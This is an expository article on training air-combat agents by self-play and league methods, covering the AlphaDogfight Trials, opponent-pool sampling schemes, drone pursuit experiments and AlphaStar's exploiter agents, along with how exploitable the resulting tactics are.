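# Self-play and league training of air-combat agents, and how exploitable their tactics are

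## Air combat as a game that a machine can learn

An air-combat agent is a computer program that flies a fighter aircraft against an opponent, in a simulator or in the air. Its policy is the rule that turns its observations into control inputs. Developers usually train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the program improves by trial and error, and very often use self-play or a league to supply the opponents. In self-play, an agent trains against its current self or saved earlier versions. In a league, a population of agents trains together, and different members have different opponents or goals. The approach came from game-playing systems such as AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, and it has produced agents that beat expert fighter pilots in simulation.

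Training against a population of agents does not guarantee that an agent will perform well against opponents outside that population. A real adversary can choose tactics that target the agent's weaknesses, and may fly in ways that no member of the population ever tried. Judging whether training in a simulator finds those weaknesses before an adversary does requires some background in both flying and game theory.

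### The geometry of a dogfight

A dogfight is combat within visual range, and most of it is a contest over where each aircraft's nose points. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe the agent that Lockheed Martin built for a 2020 contest, and they reduce the situation at any instant to a few quantities:

- Track angle: the angle between an aircraft's own nose and the opponent. At 0° the nose points straight at the opponent.
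- Adverse angle: the angle between the opponent's tail and one's own aircraft. At 0° one sits directly behind the opponent.
- Distance, and closure, the rate at which the distance changes.

When the track angle and the adverse angle are both 0°, a pilot is behind the enemy and pointing at it, which is the position every pilot wants. When both are 180°, the enemy is directly behind the pilot and aiming at him or her. When the track angle is 0° and the adverse angle is 180°, the two aircraft are pointing at each other head-on.

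Pilots learn this geometry as basic fighter manoeuvres. The US Navy's air training command, CNATRA, teaches them to student pilots from its *Flight Training Instruction, Basic Fighter Maneuvering Section Engaged Maneuvering, T-45 Strike* (2016). In that manual, the attacker aims for the control zone, a cone that runs from 2,000 to 4,000 feet behind a manoeuvring aircraft and is 20° wide at the near end and 40° at the far end. If the attacker arrives there with range, angles and closure under control, the defender cannot take the advantage away. An attacker who arrives too fast overshoots, crossing the defender's flight path or even ending up ahead of the defender's wings, and the two then swap roles.

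Many fights begin at a merge, when two aircraft flying toward each other pass. If they meet head-on at equal speed, neither pilot has a tactical advantage, and another Navy manual, *Air Combat Maneuvering*, treats this as the neutral start. Two jets flying at 400 knots each close at about 1,350 feet per second, so the merge is brief. The course of the fight then depends on which way each pilot turns.

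If both aircraft turn left (or both right), they trace two circles and chase each other's tails. Pilots call this two-circle flow or a rate fight, because the advantage usually goes to the aircraft that can turn through more degrees per second. If one turns left and the other right, both curve towards the same side of the sky and meet again nose to nose. In this one-circle fight, the aircraft with the tighter turn wins. The two demands conflict because, at a given g-load, the radius of a level turn grows with the square of the speed. Slowing down therefore tightens the circle but loses energy the pilot may want ten seconds later. CNATRA calls deliberately trading airspeed for angles an energy excursion.

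### Combat beyond visual range

Close-range combat remains possible, although long-range missiles once seemed likely to make it obsolete. According to CNATRA, American crews in Vietnam often could not use their long-range missiles and had to fight at close range, and jamming, rules of engagement or a wrongly set switch could still force two aircraft into a close-range fight. But modern air combat starts far beyond visual range, where the problem is different.

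In *BVR Sim*, an open simulator for this kind of fight, Sun and Tan (2026) list the decisions a pilot must make. The pilot must judge whether a radar track is good enough to act on, fire from a small stock of missiles (six per F-16 in their speed tests), keep supporting a missile already in flight, and evade incoming missiles. The pilot also has only noisy or incomplete information about the true state, a condition called partial observability.

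The consequences of a decision can also take a long time to appear. In one of Sun and Tan's test cases, a simulated missile fired from 16 nautical miles took 28 or 36 seconds to hit, depending on its guidance method. They present the case as a sanity check and don't claim that it validates the weapon model. Their agents choose a change of heading, altitude and speed, and whether to fire, every 0.4 seconds, so a learner makes another 70 to 90 decisions between firing and finding out whether the shot worked.

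Most of the public evidence on self-play in air combat concerns one-against-one fights with guns. The field is moving towards harder problems. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes plans in a later research programme, AIR, to work on several agents at once under partial observability.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning needs only a few ingredients. There is a state, meaning the full situation at an instant. The agent observes some or all of it and picks an action. The environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. Training adjusts the policy, usually a neural network, so as to increase the expected sum of rewards over the whole fight,

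$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The Lockheed Martin agent sets the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle 50 times per simulated second. Three separately trained policies can each fly the aircraft, and a fourth, the selector, chooses among them ten times a second. Pope and colleagues list a discount factor of 0.99 for all four. At 50 steps a second, a reward one second away is worth about 60% of an immediate one, and a reward ten seconds away is worth less than 1%. A kill that a good turn sets up ten seconds in advance therefore has very little effect on the training of the policies that fly the turn. For the slower selector, a reward ten seconds away is still worth about 37% of an immediate one.

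A worse problem at the start of training is that the agent may never receive a reward. The simulator rewards only damage, which requires holding a very narrow aim at close range, and a program that moves the controls at random will almost never manage that. The usual remedy is a shaped reward, in which the designers add smaller rewards for what they consider progress. Pope and colleagues, with advice from fighter pilots, rewarded their agent for pointing at the opponent, getting behind it and closing from behind, and penalised it for flying low.

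Reward shaping determines an agent's tactics as well as speeding up its learning. One of the three flying policies, which all fly the same aircraft, has a reward term that depends on whether the agent is behind or ahead of the opponent's wings. Well behind them, the term is at most +1 and rises as the nose points more directly at the opponent. Well ahead of them, it is about −1 wherever the nose points. That policy learned to work its way into the control zone. For the other two, the designers replaced the term with a penalty based only on track angle, and those policies learned to attack from every side, including head-on.

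The engineers who ran the contest were warier of shaped rewards. In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) note that these rewards tend to encourage behaviour nobody intended, and that they narrow the search because the designer has already supplied part of the answer. For their own agents they preferred a curriculum, a series of tasks that starts easy and gradually approaches the real fight.

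### What it means to play well

So far the opponent has been part of the environment. When it also chooses its moves, the fight becomes a game. The simplest version is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one side gains whatever the other loses. The rest of the subject relies on two ideas from game theory. A best response is the policy that scores highest against a fixed opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so neither side can do better by changing only its own policy.

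A small example helps. An attacker is closing on a defender who is in a hard turn. The attacker can press, pulling the nose out ahead of the defender for a quick shot, or lag, easing off to stay behind. The defender can hold the turn or reverse it. By the logic of the Navy's training manual, pressing too long risks a close overshoot, which a sharp reversal punishes, while reversing in front of an attacker who has stayed well back just helps the attacker. Let the payoffs to the attacker be these (invented) numbers, with the defender receiving the negative of each:

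| | Defender holds the turn | Defender reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker presses | +1 | −1 |
| Attacker lags | 0 | +1 |

The attacker's best response is to press against a defender who always holds and to lag against one who always reverses. An attacker with a fixed habit is just as easy to punish. One who always presses scores −1, because the defender reverses every time, and one who always lags scores 0, because the defender holds.

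The attacker does better by choosing at random with the right odds. Suppose the attacker presses with probability $p$. A defender who holds then concedes $p$ on average, and one who reverses concedes $1-2p$. These are equal at $p = 1/3$, so an attacker who presses one time in three averages 1/3 whatever the defender does, even if the defender knows the odds in advance. By the same calculation, the defender's best mixture is to hold two times in three. These two mixed strategies form the Nash equilibrium, and 1/3 is the value of the game. In a dogfight between identical aircraft from a neutral start, the value is 0 by symmetry.

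Nobody can list all the policies of a real dogfight in a table, so it can't be solved this way. Reinforcement learning against a frozen opponent searches for a best response to that opponent, which can be a poor policy in general. For example, always reversing is the best response to an attacker who always presses, but it gives the maximum score to an attacker who lags.

The outcome of these fights is zero-sum, but the shaped rewards the agents train on need not be. Pope and colleagues reward their agent for having its gun on the opponent between roughly 1,000 and 2,900 feet, but penalise it for being under the opponent's gun between roughly 400 and 4,100 feet. The wider penalty range encourages some caution. It also means that when two copies of the agent fight, their rewards don't sum to zero, and each learns to maximise something slightly different from winning.

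### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The best-documented case is the AlphaDogfight Trials, which DARPA, the US Defense Department's advanced research agency, ran in 2019 and 2020. The trials preceded and prepared for its Air Combat Evolution programme, which uses dogfighting as a test problem for building pilots' trust in autonomous systems. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the arena, using the open-source flight-dynamics library JSBSim for the physics. The F-16 model moves and rotates in all six degrees of freedom and takes the same control inputs as the aircraft's flight control system.

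Eight teams entered: Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. They ranged, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), from major defence contractors to a firm of four people. The events ran as follows, on the dates that DeMay and colleagues give. (DARPA's statement puts the first trial in October.)

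| Date | Event | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Trial 1, at APL | APL's agents |
| January 2020 | Trial 2, at APL | APL's agents |
| May 2020 | Trial 2.5, online | Each other, round robin |
| 18 August 2020 | Final, day 1 | APL's agents |
| 19 August 2020 | Final, day 2 | Each other, round robin |
| 20 August 2020 | Final, day 3 | Knockout among the top four, then a human pilot |

Every agent trained to win under the simulation's rules, which don't model bullets. Instead, each aircraft has a weapon engagement zone, the region in which the simulator counts its gun as effective, and an opponent loses health for as long as it stays inside. The zone is a cone projecting from the nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet out, with an aperture of 2°, or 1° either side of the nose. In Sandboxx News' *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*, Heron engineer Ben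 Bell describes a "one degree cone", and the Lockheed Martin team's gun reward starts at a track angle of about 1°. At 1,000 feet, the cone is about 35 feet across, slightly more than an F-16's wingspan.

Damage depends on distance. For an opponent in the cone at distance $d$ feet, the health lost per second is

$$D(d) = \frac{3000 - d}{2500}, \qquad 500 \le d \le 3000,$$

and zero at any other distance. At 1,000 feet this gives 2000/2500, or 0.8 per second. At 2,500 feet it gives 500/2500, or 0.2. One second of steady aim at the shorter range does as much harm as four at the longer, and the rate peaks at 1.0 at 500 feet before dropping to nothing for an attacker who gets any closer. Fights could end fast. Pope and colleagues found the time from first hit to finish generally short, sometimes a single step of the simulator, and multiplied both aircraft's health by ten in some of their training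 so that their agent would get more practice inside the cone.

An aircraft also loses if it descends through the hard deck, a floor at 1,000 feet. If both aircraft are still flying after 300 seconds, the fight is a draw. Each agent makes 50 decisions a second, so it can take at most 15,000 actions in a fight.

In the semi-finals, Lockheed Martin beat PhysicsAI 13 to 2 over 20 fights, and Heron, which had trained its agent in a league, beat Aurora 17 to 2. Heron then beat Lockheed Martin 16 to 4 in the final. Heron's agent next faced a human pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, who flew using a virtual-reality headset. The agent won all five fights, mostly with quick gun kills at the merge. Banger survived the early passes only in the fifth fight, by changing tactics. Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a graduate of the same course 5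 to 0.

If Heron and Lockheed Martin had been evenly matched and each fight independent, Heron would have scored 16 or better about six times in a thousand, so its agent was very probably the stronger against that opponent. A 5–0 result has a 1 in 32 chance on the same assumptions, which is suggestive but rests on one pilot. Both calculations overstate the evidence, because repeated fights between the same two sides from similar starts aren't really independent. The unrealistic setting is a larger reservation. APL's engineers listed perfect state information among the contest's unrealistic features, meaning that each side always knew exactly where the other was. DARPA's programme manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, said that the machine had beaten a human "in this limited environment". Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) reports that DARPA officials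 cautioned on the day of the contest that pilots were a long way from handing over control of their aircraft in combat.

### Why the opponents have to improve

APL supplied the teams with agents of increasing sophistication. The simplest, "Zombie", flies straight and level at constant speed. "Rosie" makes small changes of altitude and speed on a timer. "BUD FSM" is a finite-state machine, a short list of situations with a scripted response to each. DeMay and colleagues give the example of a script in which an agent that detects an opponent closing from behind can brake hard to make the opponent overshoot.

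An agent that trains only against that script can win without learning to dogfight. Once it learns what triggers the braking and where the other aircraft will be a second later, it can repeat the same kill indefinitely. As its win rate climbs towards 100%, it stops learning. Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting, and the APL engineers give it as their reason for training against a varied set of opponents of similar skill. Better scripts help for a while, but someone has to tune each one by hand, and a strong learner learns to beat them faster than people can write them.

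The Lockheed Martin team encountered this progression and planned for it by starting its agent against easy scripted opponents. Once the agent was winning more often than losing, the team added harder opponents, including earlier versions of the agent itself. APL went further with AlphaMav0, the top agent in its ladder, which learned to fight through self-play without human input.

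## Self-play and pools of past opponents

An agent that fights versions of itself always has opponents, and they improve as it does. Air-combat and drone researchers have used four schemes for choosing which versions it fights. The choice of scheme affects how much of its earlier skill the agent keeps and how well it copes with opponents it has never met.

### Four ways to choose the opponent

In the simplest form of self-play, the newest policy flies both aircraft and learns from both sides of the fight. If the two sides have different roles, as in pursuit and evasion, the newest pursuer trains against the newest evader and both update together. The opponent therefore changes while the agent is learning to beat it, so a turn that worked a thousand fights ago can fail now, even though the aircraft and the physics are the same. This problem, called nonstationarity, undermines standard reinforcement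 learning methods, which assume that the environment follows fixed rules.

In alternating training, one side's policy stays fixed while the other trains against it, and then they swap. *Homotopy Based Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy for Autonomous Air Combat* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) traces an air-combat version of this method to 2020 work by Zhuang Wang and colleagues. Because the opponent is fixed, each round is an ordinary search for a best response, but a long series of successful rounds can still produce no overall improvement. This can happen with the attacker that chooses between pressing and lagging and the defender that chooses between holding the turn and reversing it. If the attacker starts by always pressing, the defender learns to reverse. The attacker then learns to lag, the defender learns to hold, and the attacker learns to press again, which leaves it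 open to the same reversal.

Forgetting is the loss of an ability when training on new cases overwrites the network weights that produced it. In self-play, this can happen whenever the current opponent stops using a tactic, because training then no longer rewards the agent for being able to counter it.

One remedy is fictitious self-play, in which the developer keeps an opponent pool of frozen past versions and draws each training opponent from it with equal probability. It is named after fictitious play, a game-theory procedure in which each player best-responds to the average of the opponent's past play. In the example, whenever more than a third of the pooled attackers press, a new defender does best to reverse. As reversals become more common, later attackers shift back towards lagging. Over many rounds, the share of attackers that press and the share of defenders that reverse both approach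 one third, which is the Nash equilibrium. This convergence has been proved for two-player zero-sum games, provided that each new member is an exact best response.

The theorem has limited practical use for developers. The equilibrium belongs to the pool as a whole, so a developer would have to pick a pool member at random before every fight to use it. The newest member is only an approximate best response to the others, and developers usually field a single policy. The Lockheed Martin team, for example, entered one agent in the AlphaDogfight final.

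Pools also differ in what they start with. The beyond-visual-range system in *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) starts with a rule-based expert in the pool. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes four stages, each with a different opponent: one that flies to random points, one that goes after the agent, the agent itself, and a random pick from the policies produced in the third stage. The paper calls the last stage "league-play", but it's closer to fictitious self-play because the opponents are frozen and have no separate objectives.

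### Weighting opponents by difficulty

Uniform sampling wastes fights. After a few dozen rounds, most of the pool consists of old versions that the agent beats almost every time, and it learns little from beating them again. Prioritized fictitious self-play draws the difficult opponents more often. The rule comes from AlphaStar, which Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained to a level above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. If $x_i$ is the agent's win rate against opponent $i$, the probability of drawing that opponent is

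$$P(i) = \frac{(1-x_i)^p}{\sum_j (1-x_j)^p}.$$

The exponent $p$ sets how strongly the weights favor hard opponents. Suppose the agent beats the three members of a pool 90%, 60% and 30% of the time. With $p = 2$, the weights are $0.1^2 = 0.01$, $0.4^2 = 0.16$ and $0.7^2 = 0.49$, which sum to 0.66. Dividing each weight by 0.66 gives the last column below.

| Win rate against the opponent | Uniform | $p = 1/2$ | $p = 2$ |
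|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | 18% | 1.5% |
| 0.6 | 33% | 35% | 24% |
| 0.3 | 33% | 47% | 74% |

*Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gavin and Bronz, 2026) uses $p = 2$, while *FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark built on a fighting game, uses $p = 1/2$. Gavin and Bronz also reserve half of all matches for the current opponent, and *FootsiesGym* reserves 80%. In the three-member example, the opponent that the agent already beats 90% of the time would get about 3.5% of all matches under the *FootsiesGym* settings and less than 1% under Gavin and Bronz's.

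The win rate must be defined carefully when a fight can end in several ways. Gavin and Bronz train three drones carrying nets to catch a fourth, and any of the four can crash. They replace $x$ with a score that is near 1 for a quick catch, falls towards 0 as the catch takes longer, and equals 0 if the pursuers crash or run out of time. If the evader crashes by itself, the pursuers score 1, so they stop training against evaders that can't fly properly.

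The formula gives zero weight to an opponent that the agent always beats. That opponent is never selected again, so nothing in training would show that the agent had forgotten how to beat it. An opponent that the agent can't beat at all gets the maximum weight, and may take up a large share of the matches without the agent learning anything from them.

### Overfitting and joint-policy correlation

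Forgetting makes an agent worse against opponents it has already faced. An agent overfits to its training opponents when it does well against them but much worse against others. Either problem can occur without the other. For example, an agent that beats every past version of itself has forgotten nothing, but it may still lose to a new opponent with a different style.

Lanctot and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a measure of this kind of overfitting, joint-policy correlation. The experimenter trains several pairs of agents separately, with everything the same except the random seed. Each first player then plays with the second player from its own pair and with the second players from all the other pairs. If $\bar{D}$ is the average reward with the familiar partner and $\bar{O}$ the average with strangers, the proportional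 loss is

$$R = \frac{\bar{D} - \bar{O}}{\bar{D}}.$$

Suppose agents average 20 points with the partners they trained with and 14 with partners they didn't, a 30% loss of reward just because the partner is new. The new partners come from the same method, with the same rules and the same amount of training, so a difference in skill can't explain the loss. Lanctot and colleagues found this problem severe when agents learned independently. In coordination games with hidden information, it shrank considerably when they used their PSRO algorithm, which trains each new policy against a mixture of earlier ones.

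The measure suits games in which both players can do well together. It can't detect overfitting in a dogfight between identical aircraft, where one side's loss is the other's gain. By symmetry, the average result is zero against both familiar and unfamiliar opponents, however badly the agents have overfitted. A table of who beats whom among separately trained agents is still informative when the two sides have different jobs, as in pursuit and evasion.

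### Two pipelines from the AlphaDogfight Trials

APL's training software, the Coliseum, grew out of a project that began in 2018 to train agents for adversarial games in general. As DeMay and colleagues describe it, training runs in a loop:

1. The newest agent fights frozen earlier versions, which the Coliseum draws from a repository.
2. At intervals, the Coliseum computes the agent's win ratio in those fights.
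3. If the ratio reaches a set target, the Coliseum copies the agent into the repository, raises its version number and moves the curriculum one step closer to the real fight.
4. Training continues against the enlarged repository.

The gate in the third step admits an agent to the repository only after it has beaten the opponents already there often enough. It also makes the task harder as the agent improves, so APL could avoid most of the shaped rewards that its engineers distrusted.

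The Coliseum normally weights opponents by skill, drawing those with higher Elo ratings (the rating system from chess) more often. The prioritized formula instead uses only the agent's own record against each opponent. An old version with a poor rating but a trick that beats the newest agent would be drawn constantly under the prioritized formula and rarely under skill weighting. Skill weighting is therefore better at supplying opponents close to the agent's own level than at supplying varied ones, and the engineers wanted both.

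PHANG-MAN, the Lockheed Martin team's agent, had a more varied pool. After the easy scripts, Pope and colleagues added previous versions of PHANG-MAN, its individual flying policies on their own, and agents built to imitate those of rival teams. Some favoured attack and others defence. The agent trained against thirty opponents in addition to self-play.

Once the agent had fought every opponent 100 times and was winning more than half of its fights overall, the team began selecting opponents based on recent results. After each fight, the software updated the selection probabilities using the last 100 fights against each opponent, so that challenging opponents came up more often and those the agent consistently beat came up less often. The team kept each opponent's probability between 0.2% and 11.7%.

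The limits address both of the formula's problems. At the floor, an opponent that PHANG-MAN always beat would still appear about twice in every thousand fights, which is enough to reveal a lost skill eventually. An equal split among thirty opponents and the agent itself would give each about 3.2%, and the ceiling is less than four times that. At least nine opponents therefore had to be in regular use, and one impossible match-up couldn't take over the training.

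A pool of the agent's past versions can stop it from relapsing into earlier weaknesses, but the pool contains only tactics the agent has already tried. The team also added imitations of rival agents, which brought in some tactics from outside self-play, as far as the team could guess them.

To choose its final agent, the team ran each candidate through 100 fights against each of three opponents: the first PHANG-MAN agent in the series and two of the flying policies on their own. Pope and colleagues say they picked these because they resembled earlier versions of competitors' agents. The first agent in the series won 157 of its 300 fights and lost 105. The one the team entered won 191 and lost 57, the best margin of all the candidates. But the team had built all three test opponents, and the training pool had included opponents of the same kinds. None was a held-out opponent, meaning one that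 played no part in training or selecting the agent. The entered agent did improve against these related opponents, but it then lost 16 to 4 to Heron's. Heron may simply have had the better agent, but the team had little chance of foreseeing that from its tests.

### What a pool preserves

The clearest measurements of forgetting come from experiments with small drones. *AgilePE* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained quadrotors for one-against-one pursuit under three schemes: play against the current self, fictitious self-play and prioritized fictitious self-play. The simulated arena is 6 metres square and 3 metres high. The pursuer has to keep the evader inside a forward-facing cone of view, and the evader tries to get out of it. The main measure is the in-view rate, roughly the share of time the pursuer keeps the evader in view.

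When agents played against their current selves, results swung widely at first as each side found answers to the other. Later the in-view rate rose above 0.9 in every run and stayed there, because the evader had stopped finding any defence. Tests against a simple scripted pursuer show that the evader had learned to escape it, then lost that ability while training against a stronger one. The scripted pursuer kept the evader in view only 6% of the time after 5,000 and 10,000 training steps, but 50% of the time after 30,000.

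In the two schemes with pools, Tang and colleagues trained in rounds and added each round's policies to the pool. In fictitious self-play, half of the 2,048 simulated arenas trained the pursuer against past evaders, and the rest trained the evader against past pursuers. The table gives the results against scripted opponents at the end of training. For comparison, the scripted pursuer kept the scripted evader in view 16% of the time.

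| Training scheme | Learned pursuer against scripted evader (higher is better) | Scripted pursuer against learned evader (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Current self | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Fictitious | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Prioritized | 0.88 | 0.30 |

Training against either pool produced a much better pursuer than training against the current self. With uniform sampling, the evader became almost impossible for the scripted pursuer to follow. With prioritized sampling, the evader got worse as training went on. The scripted pursuer's in-view rate was 0.08 against the first version and 0.58 against several later ones, before dropping to 0.30. Tang and colleagues attribute this to their agents specialising against strong learned opponents. They write that this made the agents "slightly" more vulnerable to simple scripted opponents, although the evader's increase in vulnerability was more than slight.

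One would expect this if a scheme hardly ever draws opponents that the agent already beats. But the evidence for this explanation is thin, because *AgilePE* describes its priority rule in two contradictory ways, once as favouring opponents the agent beats and once as favouring those it loses to. Its text also attributes to the evader some figures that the table labels as the pursuer's. Neither problem affects the finding that play against the current self leads to collapse.

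The trained policies also flew real quadrotors without further training. In one flight, the evader dashed to the side of the arena, reversed, and got behind the pursuer while the pursuer was still turning, much as it had in simulation. Tang and colleagues present these flights as examples and give no success rates.

The most detailed record of fictitious self-play for an aircraft with realistic dynamics is in *A Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for 6-DOF UCAV Air-to-Air Combat* (Chai, Chen and colleagues, 2022), and it covers only three generations. The aircraft was an F-16 model with six degrees of freedom. Its weapon engagement zone, meant to represent heat-seeking missiles, was a 30° cone reaching 3 kilometres, far more generous than the zone in the AlphaDogfight Trials. The combat policy chose the throttle and the roll and pitch rates, and a second, separately trained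 network turned those choices into movements of the control surfaces. The agent received +100 for shooting the opponent down and −100 for losing the aircraft or breaking the altitude limits, with no shaped reward for tactics.

The pool began with a single policy that flew straight and level. Each generation trained a fresh combat network against opponents drawn uniformly from the pool, until its average reward stopped rising, and then joined the pool itself. Later generations took longer to level off because the pool had become harder. Chai and colleagues then ran 64 fights for each pairing. The win rates were:

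| | Straight and level | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 0.859 | | |
| Second generation | 0.953 | 0.875 | |
| Third generation | 0.938 | 0.781 | 0.844 |

The third generation beat everything that came before it, so training against the whole pool had kept its skills broad. It won 50 of 64 fights against the first generation, whereas the second generation had won 56. Chai and colleagues explain that an agent trained for the best average result over a pool may do worse against a particular member. The six-fight gap could also be chance. Every opponent the third generation faced in these tests had been in its training pool, so the results don't show whether it overfitted to that pool.

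### How pool-trained agents fare against strangers

Gavin and Bronz provide the missing comparison by pitting net-carrying drone agents from separate training runs against one another. In their full method, one team trains against frozen opponents until its score against the whole opposing pool passes a threshold. It then adds a snapshot of itself to its own pool, and training switches to the other team. They compared this method with training pursuers only against the latest evader and with training them only against a scripted evader. Each pairing flew 10,000 simulated episodes of up to ten seconds. The table shows how often the three pursuers caught the evader.

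| Pursuers trained against | Scripted evader | Evader trained on latest pursuers only | Evader trained with a prioritized pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted evader only | 65.2% | 23.0% | 3.5% |
| Latest evader only | 69.3% | 50.9% | 22.5% |
| Prioritized pool | 88.1% | 93.3% | 88.4% |

The top row shows severe overfitting. Pursuers that caught their training opponent in about two thirds of episodes caught the best learned evader in 3.5%. They crashed in 84.3% of episodes against that evader, which survived the full ten seconds in 11.9%.

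The last column overstates the pool's advantage, because the pool-trained pursuers (bottom row) had trained against earlier versions of that evader, while the other two sets had never faced it. The middle column is a fairer test. The pursuers in the second row had trained against that evader and caught it about half the time. The pool-trained pursuers had never faced it but caught it in 93.3% of episodes, so their advantage can't come from familiarity with the opponent.

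Gavin and Bronz caution that three pursuers leave a single evader few escape routes, which probably makes overfitting to the latest opponent less of a problem for the pursuers than it would be in an even fight. The unfamiliar evaders in the table also came from the same simulator and closely related training methods. A human pilot or another team's agent could differ from the training pool much more than these evaders did.

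### When the current self is enough

Each fight against an old version from the pool takes the place of one that could address the agent's current weaknesses. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (Patwa, 2026) describes a test in which this drawback may have outweighed the pool's benefit. Big 2 is a card game for four players who can't see one another's hands. Patwa trained agents on a single laptop for 320,000 games each, then tested them in 1,000 games against each of three scripted opponents. In each test game, the agent played against three copies of the same script, so a player as strong as the script would win 25% of games.

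| Training opponents | Against random play | Against a greedy script | Against a stronger script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current self | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Pool of past versions | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| The stronger script only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |

Training against the current self did better than training against the pool in all three comparisons, by 1.4 to 3.2 percentage points. Gaps this small could be due to chance, since each figure is based on 1,000 games and a single training run, and Patwa warns against reading much into small differences. But training against the current self also did better in all three comparisons with a second learning algorithm, by somewhat larger margins, so its lead probably isn't due to chance alone. Patwa's explanation is that old versions make mistakes the current agent has already learned to exploit, so fights against them teach it less. Prioritized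 sampling is meant to fix this problem with uniform sampling, but Patwa didn't test a prioritized pool.

In the bottom row, agents that trained only against the stronger script did worse against it than agents that had never trained against it. Similarly, in the drone results, pursuers trained on the scripted evader caught it less often than pool-trained pursuers did. A predictable opponent may repeatedly lead the learner through the same few situations, and the learner can settle on a mediocre response without trying better ones, even though training against one fixed opponent should in principle find the best response to it.

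Patwa's result gives reason to doubt that a small project needs a pool, but it is weaker evidence about air combat. A pool's benefit depends on training long enough for an agent to lose skills. Tang and colleagues' evader, for example, performed best a third of the way through training. Patwa also expects that a pool might make agents more robust if training lasted longer. None of the three scripts in the card game searched for the agent's weak points, so they could miss a skill it had lost.

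## Leagues and agents trained to exploit

The agents in a pool of past selves were all trained to beat whichever opponent they met. A league adds agents with other training goals. The most important is the exploiter, which is trained only to beat a particular target. An exploiter is useful even if it beats its target with only one trick and loses to every other agent, because the target can then train against that trick.

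DeepMind (2019) compares exploiters to a human player's practice partners. Someone who wants to get better at StarCraft may ask friends to play particular strategies. The friends try to expose that person's flaws rather than learn to beat every opponent, and the person improves as a result.

### AlphaStar's three roles

A StarCraft II player picks one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, and each race has its own units and buildings. AlphaStar's league trained twelve agents at once, four for each race: a main agent, a main exploiter and two league exploiters. All of them started from networks that had learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games. During training, the agents kept adding frozen copies of themselves to the league, and after 44 days it held almost 900. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* gives these rules for each role:

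| Role | Opponents | When it adds a frozen copy | Reset to the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% current main agents; 50% frozen copies of all kinds, hard ones more often; 15% past main exploiters and old main agents it can no longer beat | At regular intervals | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, or earlier versions of them while it is losing badly | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or runs out of time | Every time it adds a copy |
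| League exploiter | Frozen copies of all kinds, hard ones more often | When it beats the whole league in over 70% of games, or runs out of time | One time in four when it adds a copy |

The three roles differ only in these respects. An exploiter is rewarded for winning, like the others, with no special reward for finding flaws. It specializes because of the opponents it faces.

The main exploiter is trained to find weaknesses in the current main agents. A newly reset exploiter is far weaker than those agents and would learn little from losing every game, so when its chance of winning is below 20%, it plays half its games against frozen earlier versions of them. Each earlier version is weighted by $x(1-x)$, where $x$ is the exploiter's win rate against it. The weight is highest at a 50% win rate and falls to zero for versions the exploiter always or never beats.

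League exploiters are trained to find strategies that no member of the league can counter. Main exploiters don't target league exploiters, so a league exploiter can keep a strategy that would be easy to punish. A main exploiter might miss such a strategy because it trains only against the main agents, and a main agent might never find it because it has to do well against the whole league.

The resets keep the search varied. A main exploiter that has found one winning trick would probably keep refining it, so the league freezes a copy and resets the exploiter to the imitation network to make it look for another. The league never resets main agents, because the developers intend to deploy them.

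An exploiter improves the main agent only if the two play each other often enough. Suppose a main agent beats 99 members of a league 90% of the time and a new exploiter only 20% of the time. Uniform sampling would give the exploiter 1% of the games. The prioritized formula with an exponent of 2 gives it a weight of $0.8^2 = 0.64$, against a total of $99 \times 0.1^2 = 0.99$ for the others, or about 39% of the games. As the main agent learns to beat the exploiter, that share shrinks. Vinyals and colleagues also note that under uniform sampling, an agent could ignore a strong but rare counter-strategy.

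### What the exploiters contributed

To measure the value of each role, the AlphaStar team trained smaller leagues on a single map, with Protoss against Protoss, and added one role at a time. The published results were:

| Members of the league | Elo rating of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
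| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Relative population performance compares two whole leagues. Each league picks its best mixture of members, and the score is the expected result when the two mixtures play each other. A high score means that a league has a mixture that beats the other league's members.

The last column is weaker evidence about the main agents than it seems, because the exploiters are themselves members of the league and can be part of its mixture. A league could score well because of its exploiters even if its main agents were weak. The Elo ratings are better evidence, since they cover only the main agents, and they rose by 284 points in all. But the opponents used for those ratings included twenty early league exploiters from AlphaStar's full training run. Main agents that had practised against league exploiters may have been used to such opponents, which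 could explain part of the last gain.

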